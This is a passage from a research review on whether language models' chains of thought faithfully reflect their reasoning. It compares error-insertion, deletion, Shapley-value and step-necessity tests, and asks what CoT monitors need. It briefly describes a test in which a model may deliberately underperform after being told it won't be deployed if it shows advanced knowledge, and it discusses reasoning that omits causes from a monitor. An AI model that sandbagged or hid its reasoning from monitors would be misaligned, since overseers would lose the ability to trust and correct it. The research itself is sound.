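| | BBH | 20.2 | 16.8 | 42.3 | 41.0 |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on the benchmarks they found harder. The same pattern appeared across MMLU subjects, where Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the content of the chain of thought constrains what the model outputs next on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

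The comparison between benchmarks is confounded because GSM8K was both the easiest for Gemma and the only one with altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted false statements into GSM8K chains and altered numbers in multistep arithmetic, a hard BBH task. The table gives the share of continuations in which Gemma followed the error.

| | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
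| Altered numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was higher on the hard task with either kind of edit. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. The 0.8% understates how much the type of edit mattered on the hard task. In multistep arithmetic, altering numbers instead of inserting false statements raised propagation by 46 points. With false statements, propagation was only 12 points higher on the hard task than on the easy one.

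On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, altered numbers had slightly less effect than false statements. Jia and Mu describe the altered numbers as off-topic noise in those tasks, so many of the null results may come from weak perturbations. Propagation varied little with the size of the alteration. It stayed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, whether they added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3.

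The position of the edit also mattered. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, but 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. A late edit leaves more correct working before it, which could support the original answer. It also leaves fewer steps in which the error can spread, and Jia and Mu found that having fewer remaining steps explains part of the difference.

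These results are good evidence that the text in Gemma's chain often affects its answer on hard questions, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the chain on easy ones. If the model is more confident on easy questions, an edit with the same influence will flip fewer answers. The question also stays in the context, so the model can compute the answer from it, repair the error, or do both. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a high bypass rate is compatible with a chain that accurately reflects the model's internal computation, which their test does not examine.

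DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the only one of the three models trained specially for reasoning, followed far fewer errors, and the rate didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu suggest that the training made it more likely to check its work, but the way they set up the test may also explain the result. They edited the numbered steps that this model writes after a separate thinking phase, so it would normally have worked through the problem once already. Any of that thinking still in view would give it a second source for the correct values. They also kept only solutions with at least four such steps, which left out many of the easier MMLU questions.

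### Telling silent bypass from self-correction

Jia and Mu used another language model as a judge to sort most of the less obvious continuations. To test how much the labels depended on the judge's instructions, they took the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error and judged each of them again under four wordings. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0%, under a wording that defined bypass strictly, to 89.2%, under one that defined correction strictly. Young concluded from a smaller disagreement between classifiers that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

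The number of continuations labelled error propagation could not change, because Jia and Mu didn't put those continuations through the four wordings. The constant count is therefore not independent evidence that the label is reliable.

One borderline case shows why the judge's instructions matter. The edited step gave the value of "not(True)" as True. The model then evaluated "not(True) and False" as "False and False", which is False, using the right value for not(True) without commenting on the wrong one. This counts as self-correction under the original instructions, because the model corrected the error through computation, but as bypass under the stricter wording, because nothing in the text refers to the error. The example is also a poor test of the chain, since "True and False" is False too, and the model would have given the same answer if it had followed the error.

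Jia and Mu then asked two people to label 500 continuations independently, without seeing the existing labels. They were to label a correct answer as self-correction only if the continuation contained some sign that the model had detected the error, such as a rejection of the option the error supported. With that rule, the annotators agreed on 97.4% of the continuations and never disagreed about which ones had followed the error. People can therefore distinguish bypass from self-correction consistently once the boundary is defined.

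The human labels also show that the original judge overcounted self-correction. The annotators agreed with the published three-way labels on only 76.0% of the sample, and they read 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections as bypass. The wording with the strict definition of correction matched their judgement most often, 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the original wording. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so these figures can't be used directly to correct the shares in the table, but Gemma's self-correction rates on MMLU and BBH are probably too high.

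The published rate of error propagation on BBH was also too high. Of 35 BBH continuations chosen because they were labelled as following an error, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these, the scoring program had mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the answer. In a small random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 BBH continuations, compared with 11 in the published labels. They found it in 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but the gap between BBH and the others shrank.

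Even if annotators agreed perfectly, they would only establish what the model wrote. If the model continues "So she has 8 apples total", they will correctly label this bypass. The model may have added the numbers from the question, repaired the written sum without comment, or taken the total from another line. Only the first is a different mechanism, so the bypass rate doesn't measure how often the model ignores its chain of thought.

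In an earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) classified recoveries differently. They inserted wrong numbers into correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and sorted the recoveries by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or stated the correct value directly after the error. Jia and Mu's annotators would count a recalculation that never mentions the error as silent bypass, so the same continuation can get different labels in the two studies.

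The models in that study are old, but one of its experiments is still useful because it varied how much the text supported the correct value. When Yee and colleagues changed a number that had already appeared correctly, GPT-4 still reached the right answer in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. When they changed a newly calculated number, it recovered in 74% to 79%. When they changed that number in two places, recovery fell to between 26% and 54%. We would expect this if some null results depend on a correct copy elsewhere in the text. It also suggests that the model was using the chain, since the number of times the wrong value appeared should not affect a model that computed everything from the question.

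Larger errors led to more recoveries. Adding 101 instead of 1 to a number raised GPT-4's recovery rate on one dataset from 77% to 100%. A bigger edit may be easier to notice, so it isn't necessarily a stronger test of whether the model uses the text.

Yee and colleagues found that such changes affected faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, and took this as evidence of two distinct mechanisms. That conclusion is less secure than the finding itself. When they told Claude 3 Opus to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, its total recovery rate rose by 3 to 7 points on three datasets and by 13 on the fourth. Faithful recoveries rose from about 3% of all responses to between 12% and 17%, and on the first three datasets they rose by more than the total did. The instruction may therefore have changed how often the model wrote about its repairs as well as how often it made them. A single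 repair process that the model only sometimes reports could produce part of the same pattern.

### Removing the question

If a model recovers from an error by computing the answer from the question, removing the question should prevent the recovery. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this as a control in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. All four write their final answer separately, after the thinking trace. The researchers placed an arithmetic error near the start of the trace and let the model continue to the end.

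In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model kept this error throughout its thinking and got $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, with no mention of the different result in its thinking.

On GSM8K, the three R1 models gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 77% of cases, and openly corrected the thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its thinking more often, in 42.7% of cases, and gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1%. Phan and colleagues attribute these right answers after wrong thinking to a hidden ability to detect and correct errors. They considered two other explanations: that the models had memorised the answers to a public benchmark, and that they ignored the trace and solved the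 problem again at the end.

To test for memorisation, they rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings. To test whether the models ignored the trace, they used one control that removed the question and another that forced the final answer to begin "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often a right answer followed wrong thinking.

| Model | Original problems (%) | Rewritten problems (%) | Question removed (%) | Answer must refer to the thinking (%) |
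|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 |
| R1 14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1 8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

The rewritten problems make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Removing the question lowered the recovery rate by 7 to 15 points, but most recoveries remained. In those runs the models must have read the trace, because the numbers appeared nowhere else, and this rules out a machine like adder B.

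The control doesn't establish Phan and colleagues' further conclusion that the models were not bypassing the trace. In the duck example, the trace still contains the whole problem (she collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and charges $2), so the model could take these numbers and solve it again without using any of the written results. The control also doesn't show what the model does when the question is present, so Adder D, which uses the chain only as a fallback, would pass too.

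The forced opening is weaker evidence, because a model can write "Based on my thinking above" and then recalculate everything, as the largest R1 model did with the ducks. But on a harder set of maths problems, the phrase reduced this model's rate from 53.8% to 32.2%, which suggests that the surrounding wording can affect how much the final answer depends on the trace.

A model may also represent an error internally without correcting it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from models' internal states whether their reasoning was correct, even when the models expressed high confidence in it, but could not use this signal to fix the errors. Phan and colleagues likewise found few recoveries when they did not alter the traces. When the 8B model reached a wrong conclusion by itself on GSM8K, it gave the right final answer only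 about one time in nine. This is unsurprising, because the inserted errors were simple slips in problems that the models could often solve, while a model's own wrong conclusions tend to come on problems it finds hard. A high recovery rate from inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles its own.

### Edits that change the reasoning but not the answer

A model can reach the same answer after its chain of thought has been changed considerably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. Two of their seven kinds of edit kept the content correct, by rewording the chain so far or adding a correct step written by another model. The other five inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a made-up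 mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated chain. They sampled eight continuations after each edit and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five were right.

The models recovered from most edits almost every time, in maths, science and logic. The smallest model did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. The recovery rates are high partly because the researchers kept only problems that all the models had already solved. We would expect parallel computation and high initial confidence to produce the most null results on such problems.

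The text after the edits shows that the models responded to them. Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to count sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". These made up about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The reasoning also became longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled its length on average, though a few models account for much of that increase.

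Von Recum and colleagues regard doubt as a central part of recovery. Some of their evidence supports this, since adding "Wait" after an edit improved results on the logic problems, usually by a few percentage points and by 20.5 points when the edit was an early switch to an unrelated chain. But a model can express doubt without having found an error. After a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Doubt may be a response to unfamiliar text as well as to mistakes. An edit can also change how the model uses the edited step. Kang and colleagues found that models shifted their attention away from such steps.

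Rewording reduced accuracy most consistently, even though a check of a sample of the reworded chains found their meaning intact. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Only 7.6% of the sentences they wrote afterwards expressed doubt, and several models' chains became about 60% shorter. The models may have become less accurate because they copied a style in which they checked their work less. This is a simpler explanation than hidden information in the original wording, which Lanham and colleagues considered a possible cause when paraphrasing lowers accuracy.

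In a final experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model start the reasoning, edited it 30% of the way through, and had another model finish. Robustness depended far more on the model that finished than on the one that started. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, while the smallest model was robust on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. A strong model may recover more often because it is better at repairing the reasoning it reads, or because it can solve the problem without that reasoning.

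## What a changed answer shows, and the dispute over calling it faithfulness

If an edit to the chain of thought changes the answer and nothing else differs between the two runs, the answer must depend on the edited text, because a model that ignored its chain of thought on this question would give the same answer both times. One changed answer is therefore enough to show dependence, but the answer could still depend on the text even if many edits left it unchanged.

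Most models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change between two runs of the same prompt. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, allows for this by treating the model's behaviour as random and comparing runs with and without an intervention. Individual runs can still be ambiguous. In one of the study's tests, the model gets a cybersecurity question and a warning that its developers won't deploy it if they discover that it has advanced knowledge of the subject. If it answers wrongly and its chain of thought doesn't mention the warning, it may have failed on purpose or not known the answer.

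The dependence also holds only in the context where the experimenter found it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, gave Llama 2 70B a sentence about three people riding a carriage with four horses, and asked how it relates to the claim that the horses are scrawny. The model put 75% on "neutral" and explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model put 94% on "contradiction" and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The new answer depends on "joyous", which the explanation mentions. But the model may have inferred that joyous horses are well fed, or it may just tend to answer "contradiction" when one sentence is cheerful and the other isn't. The result also doesn't show how the model reached "neutral" without the word.

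### Edits that change how the model answers

Some edits supply an answer to copy. On multiple-choice questions, Jia and Mu inserted statements such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". A model that then answers B may have repeated the statement without using the rest of the chain. They found that words unique to the inserted text reappeared in the continuation more often when the model followed the error than when it bypassed it. This is good evidence that the edit caused many of the wrong answers. But copying would produce the same overlap, so the result doesn't show that the model used its own earlier steps the way it used the inserted text.

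An edit can supply an answer or, as Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged, shift the model's attention. It can also put the model in a situation it rarely encounters. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrates this with a thought experiment in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to take control of your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of your answer. The test counts you as faithful if you say "Italian", which is consistent with words you didn't choose, and as unfaithful if you say "French", which is correct. Neither reply shows how you would normally answer.

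Jia and Mu defend such edits because models increasingly continue from text they didn't write, including tool output, retrieved documents and the reasoning of other AI systems. The edited run is the relevant case for someone who wants to know whether a false statement in a retrieved document will change the answer. It is weaker evidence of what the model does with a chain it wrote itself.

The edit may even start a process that the unedited run doesn't use, as Kang and colleagues noted. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe an earlier attack that builds such a system deliberately. A classifier e first detects whether someone has tampered with its input x, for instance by deleting a word, and then passes it to one of two models:

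e(x) = f(x) if x is an original input, and ψ(x) if someone has altered it

Every deletion test on this system measures ψ, while f makes all the ordinary predictions. If f ignores a word that ψ relies on, the test will show that the system depends on the word, which is true for the altered inputs but not for the predictions the tester wanted to explain. Ju and colleagues point out that the attack fails once people can see how the system is built, and they see no compelling reason to test models as black boxes when their internals are accessible.

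They also show that small edits can change the reasoning of a model not designed as a trick. They trained a model to select a fifth of the words in a film review, then classify the review as positive or negative from those words alone. The selected words therefore show directly what information it used. They then replaced up to 10% of each review's words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. For 31.8% of reviews, they found a version where the new selection had no word in common with the old. With 20% of the words replaced, this rose to 50.5%. Because they searched for such cases, these aren't the rates for ordinary edits, but the results are strong evidence against the assumption that a small change in wording leaves the process unchanged.

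### The earlier debate over deletion tests

Much of this argument took place before chains of thought became common, in work on feature attribution. An attribution method scores each word of an input for its influence on the prediction. Researchers often check the scores by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

Ju and colleagues object that the check is itself an attribution method. It removes one word and records the change, which is how leave-one-out, the simplest attribution method, calculates its scores. The check therefore measures how closely two attribution methods agree, and its result depends on the kind of edit. On a film-review classifier, they compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which blanks out the surrounding words. Higher scores are better.

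| Edit used in the check | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blank out words marked as unimportant | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the check uses an edit like its own. Some of the gaps are small, but the ranking also reversed under a second way of scoring. All these measurements accurately describe how the classifier responds to a particular edit, but it is a mistake to treat any one of them as the truth about which words the classifier relied on in the original review.

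Other researchers worried that edited inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. If confidence falls after a deletion, the model may have lost useful information, or it may just be handling unfamiliar text badly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with this framing. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a given trained model, since the experimenter replaced some words and the prediction changed, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

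Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned about a word, when much of the score can come from an accident of training. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter measures the importance of "good" by replacing it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model gives "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive and the mask 0.5, so the word's importance is 0.4. A second model, trained from a different random start, treats every real word as the first model does but gives the mask 0.8, so the importance of "good" is only 0.1.

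Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the model on inputs with most of the words removed, so that such inputs become familiar. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But it doesn't much help someone testing a finished language model, because retraining would produce a different model. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about edited chains of thought, where even a paraphrase may take the model outside its training data.

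### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the existing tests all measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, and that none measures faithfulness. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation could agree while coming from separate pathways inside the model. A model that passes a test might also prove inconsistent under another edit.

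To support this, they ran seven earlier tests and their own measure on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows some of their results on e-SNLI, a task in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are the percentage of explanations that each test counted as faithful.

| Test | An unchanged answer counts as | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
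|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing features | Faithful | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | Unfaithful | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | Unfaithful | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | Unfaithful | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Faithful | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

GPT-2, a very weak model, almost never changed its answer after any edit, so it scored 100% on tests that reward an unchanged answer and 0% on tests that penalise one. These scores result from the scoring rule, and we can't learn anything about the model's explanations from them.

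Adding a mistake to Llama 2 7B's chain changed its answer in 58% of cases, which counts in this test as evidence that the model was using the chain. But a paraphrase, which should keep the meaning, changed the answer in 53%. On this task, seven of the 11 models changed their answers more often after a paraphrase than after a mistake. Any edit may have disturbed the models, or random sampling may have varied the answers. There was also little successful reasoning to test, because all 11 models got between 32% and 42% right when they wrote a chain, and guessing gives 33%. A tester can't attribute a changed answer to the content of a mistake without knowing how often answers change after a harmless edit or no edit.

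Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison is convincing evidence that the tests don't all measure one thing, but it leaves open whether any of them measures part of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava found similar disagreements in somewhat newer models and drew a milder conclusion. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting for 60%. They therefore count these chains as faithful by a different standard, and argue that no single measure is enough. A chain can fail the hint test and still meet this other standard, because an answer can depend on a chain that leaves out the hint.

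### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which parts of the input contribute to the answer with which parts contribute to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. To find the Shapley value φⱼ of a word j, one blanks out various subsets of the other words, measures how much restoring j changes the probability of the output, and takes a weighted average of the changes. There are too many subsets to try them all. An input of 50 words has about a quadrillion, so the researchers would sample 101. (The method actually works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

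They then scale the values so that inputs of different kinds are comparable:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

If the output is longer than one word, they average rⱼ over all its words. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and another for the explanation, C(E). The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = C(P) · C(E) / ( ‖C(P)‖ ‖C(E)‖ )

Suppose an input has three words, which contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute to the explanation in the same proportions, the score is 1. If they contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score is about 0.26. The lowest possible score is −1.

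CC-SHAP gives a graded score, varies little between runs and needs no handwritten edits. GPT-2's chains on e-SNLI, for example, scored 0.00 instead of a perfect score or a complete failure. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size, though they couldn't exclude one.

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures consistency, not faithfulness. It shows which words each output depends on, but not how the model uses them. A model that adds two numbers column by column and one that recalls a memorised sum both depend on the same digits. Calculating Shapley values also involves blanking out words, so CC-SHAP still has the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank say that testing for faithfulness will require analysing the model's inner workings, which they liken to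 using a lie detector that picks up signs a suspect can't easily suppress.

### Siegel and colleagues' reply

Siegel and colleagues defend the word "faithfulness". They argue that if changing an input changes the model's output probabilities, the experimenter has learned a property of the true reasoning process, namely that it depends on this input in this context. The experimenter can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence, as the explanation about the joyous horses did.

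Siegel and colleagues also deny that looking inside a model guarantees a better test. Their example is Contrast Consistent Search, which uses internal activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues think a robust measure may need both behavioural and internal tests.

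Much of this dispute is about the word "faithfulness". Both sides accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of it, and both accept that the tests don't observe the computation directly. In the horse example, they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the result consistency or partial faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues are right that the test does more than compare two statements, because it establishes what one of them depends on. But knowing what a statement depends on isn't enough to identify the process that produced it, as adders C and D show.

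Whether internal measurements are useful, on the other hand, is a question of fact. Parcalabescu and Frank expect them to reveal what consistent outputs can hide, while Siegel and colleagues give an example of one that misled researchers. To settle how reliable such measurements are, researchers would have to try them on models whose reasoning they already know, because neither a general argument for looking inside a model nor a single failed method is enough.

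The two sides are closer on chains of thought than their labels make them seem. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where an explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, where the prediction must also depend on the written reasoning. They recommend measuring dependence separately, partly because a model might use words in ways a human reader wouldn't recognise. So they too would not conclude that the chain explains the answer just because editing the chain changed the answer.

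### How complete an explanation has to be

Barez and colleagues, including Siegel, call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it includes all the relevant causes. By this standard, a chain can affect the answer and still be unfaithful because it omits another cause. They add that a chain needn't match the internal computation one-to-one, which makes the standard less demanding but also less exact.

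In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that it is unreasonable to expect a chain of thought to be a complete explanation, since a difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors and nobody expects a person to list them all. Many tests instead check whether the answer depends on the chain alone, and the post objects to that too. On an easy question, the same earlier reasoning may produce both the chain and the answer, so the chain can be an accurate transcript even if editing it changes nothing. An explanation can also be inaccurate when the answer does depend on the chain alone, because the text might appear to argue for the answer on one ground while carrying a hidden argument that decides it.

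*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) likewise treats a complete causal account as an ideal that explanations can only partly meet. The study examines a narrower relation, in which one step depends on an earlier one if removing only the earlier step changes the later step's meaning. This dependence is much easier to test, although removing a step is also an edit and may change how the model proceeds.

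Even if an explanation need not be complete, one still has to distinguish an incomplete explanation from a misleading one. Zaman and Srivastava tried to do this by sampling each hinted question 128 times. They reasoned that if a chain of thought omits a hint only because it compresses the reasoning, further samples should sometimes mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. For two other models, that chance stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

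The 90% figure could arise even if the model rarely mentions the hint. If each of 16 samples independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one would do so 89% of the time. A chain that mentions the hint also doesn't show that the chains omitting it came from the same process. The experiment does show that the model can report this kind of hint, so the omissions are unlikely to be due to a complete inability to recognise or describe it.

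### What a monitor needs

Monitoring an AI system by reading its chain of thought may not require a full account of its computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, asks whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Jia and Mu ask only whether a chain is load-bearing, meaning how tightly its text constrains what the model outputs next. They hold that a monitor is informative only if the chain causally shapes the output.

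Guan and colleagues instead use monitorability, which they define as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's actions, such as whether it will do harm. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and clears 95% of harmless ones would score 0.855, while random guessing would score 0.25. In their tests, monitors given only the chain did much better than monitors given only the actions and final answer.

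By this definition, the chain doesn't have to influence the answer. A model might decide on a harmful action without relying on the chain, but still write its plan there. Editing the plan wouldn't change the action, but reading it would still warn the monitor. Jia and Mu's edits rarely changed the answer on easy tasks, but their claim that the chain carries no signal on those tasks doesn't follow from this result.

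As nostalgebraist points out, long sequences of dependent steps have to pass through the written text, because a model can do only so much computation before producing the next word. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model can't drop the reasoning without doing worse. But it could stop writing down a plan it didn't need, for example after further training, and perform just as well. This is a reason to expect load-bearing reasoning, which the model needs for the task, to remain in the text, though humans may not be able to read it.

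A changed answer also doesn't show that the chain of thought left nothing out. *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning*, a forum post by a researcher who worked under Siegel, argues that omissions are worse for a monitor than false additions. An irrelevant reason listed beside the real one gives the monitor more to sort through, but the monitor can't find the real reason by reading if the chain omits it. Editing a stated reason may change the answer in either case.

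## Black-box test designs that separate more cases

When an experimenter alters one line of a chain of thought and the answer stays the same, the result could have several causes. Better experiments can rule out some of them without looking inside the model, but each design relies on its own assumptions.

### Altering a step and its surroundings

If a chain states a total twice, the model can take it from either copy, so altering one copy may have no effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address this by altering each step under two conditions, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. They shift the step's numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then add the words "The final result is" after the step to make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its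 answer from the full chain.

Let P(context, step) be the probability of y*, with 1 for intact and 0 for altered. Zhao and colleagues calculate two effects and average their sizes:

necessity = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)

sufficiency = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)

True-Thinking Score = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

Necessity is how much the probability of y* falls when only this step is wrong. Sufficiency is how much a correct step raises that probability when the numbers before it are wrong. The table covers cases where every probability is 0 or 1.

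| Case | P(1, 1) | P(1, 0) | P(0, 1) | P(0, 0) | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step or context is enough alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step and context are both required | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the step matters (adder A, last line) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the context matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adder B (question only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
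| Adder C (checks and repairs the chain) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step plays different roles in the first two rows, but both rows have the same score. The two effects are therefore more informative than their average. A test that measured only necessity would count the step in the first row as unused. Zhao and colleagues found that the two effects often differed for the same step in real chains.

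This design can therefore detect a step whose influence other steps were hiding, provided that altering the earlier numbers stops them from supporting the answer. It can't detect a step that the model repairs. Adder C uses the question to correct every altered number, so it answers 647 in all four conditions and scores 0, like adder B, even though it reads the chain.

Publishing the four probabilities as well would help, because a score of 0 in the table can mean either that the answer survived every alteration or that it failed whenever the context was wrong, even when the model could see a correct step. The second pattern is much better evidence that the model ignored the step.

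The score can also miss the influence of early steps. Suppose a model can add 204 + 443 only by writing every line. If it has to answer right after the first line, it will get the total wrong whether that line contains 604 or 605. The line scores 0, although the next line would have depended on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not capture every causal pathway. This problem could partly explain their finding that later steps tend to score higher.

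The study first appeared in October 2025 and now includes models from 2026. The study calls a step decorative if it scores at most 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, a harder competition, steps by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

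Zhao and colleagues conclude that leading models often write reasoning they don't use. The scores alone support only the weaker claim that altering low-scoring steps barely changes the probability of the answer. Their conclusion gets some further support from a test in which they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The low-scoring steps were therefore mostly dispensable even as a group, though the model may still have read them when they were there.

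They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but those figures give one third.

### Making the question too hard to answer directly

If adders C and D both add perfectly, no input-output test can separate them. A test can separate them if D's direct addition works for three-digit numbers but fails for twelve-digit ones, while C can still check one line of working at a time. When the tester provides a twelve-digit sum and a correct, unaltered chain, C reports the right total, but D reports a wrong one because it uses the chain only when the question is missing.

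But D is unusually rigid. A more realistic alternative, adder E, adds directly when it can and copies the last total in the chain when the sum is too long. The tester needs both a long sum and a corrupted chain to separate E from C.

| Adder | Short sum, chain intact | Short sum, chain corrupted | Long sum, chain intact | Long sum, chain corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (checks and repairs the chain) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
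| D (question first, chain only if there is no question) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| E (question first, chain if the sum is too long) | Right | Right | Right | Copies the error |

If a model can't compute a long sum directly but still answers correctly after one line of its chain of thought is corrupted, it must have read the chain, either to repair that line or to use other parts. An unchanged answer is usually taken to support the opposite conclusion, as in the Anthropic study by Lanham and colleagues, where it counted as evidence that the model wasn't using its chain. The model also has to answer immediately, because if it can keep writing, it might work through the sum again from the question.

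This argument depends on the model being unable to answer without the chain, which the tester can check by asking the question alone. If accuracy is a with the chain and b without it, the chain made the difference on at least a − b of the questions. On the algebra problems in the Anthropic study, accuracy rose from 28% to 43%, so the chain made the difference on at least 15% of them. The true share could be much higher, because a chain can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which partly offsets the gain. Replacing the chain with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from extra computation alone.

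The result may not apply to easier questions. An adder could use C's method on long sums and B's on short ones, so it would pass every test on the long sums while ignoring the chain on the short ones. Jia and Mu found that errors spread more often on hard tasks, which would fit a model that switches methods in this way, but also one that is just less confident on hard tasks.

### Edits that predict a particular new answer

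A changed answer is stronger evidence if the experimenter predicted it. Replacing 604 with 404 in the opening example should change the answer to 447 if the model uses the altered number. An edit that only confused the model would rarely produce exactly 447.

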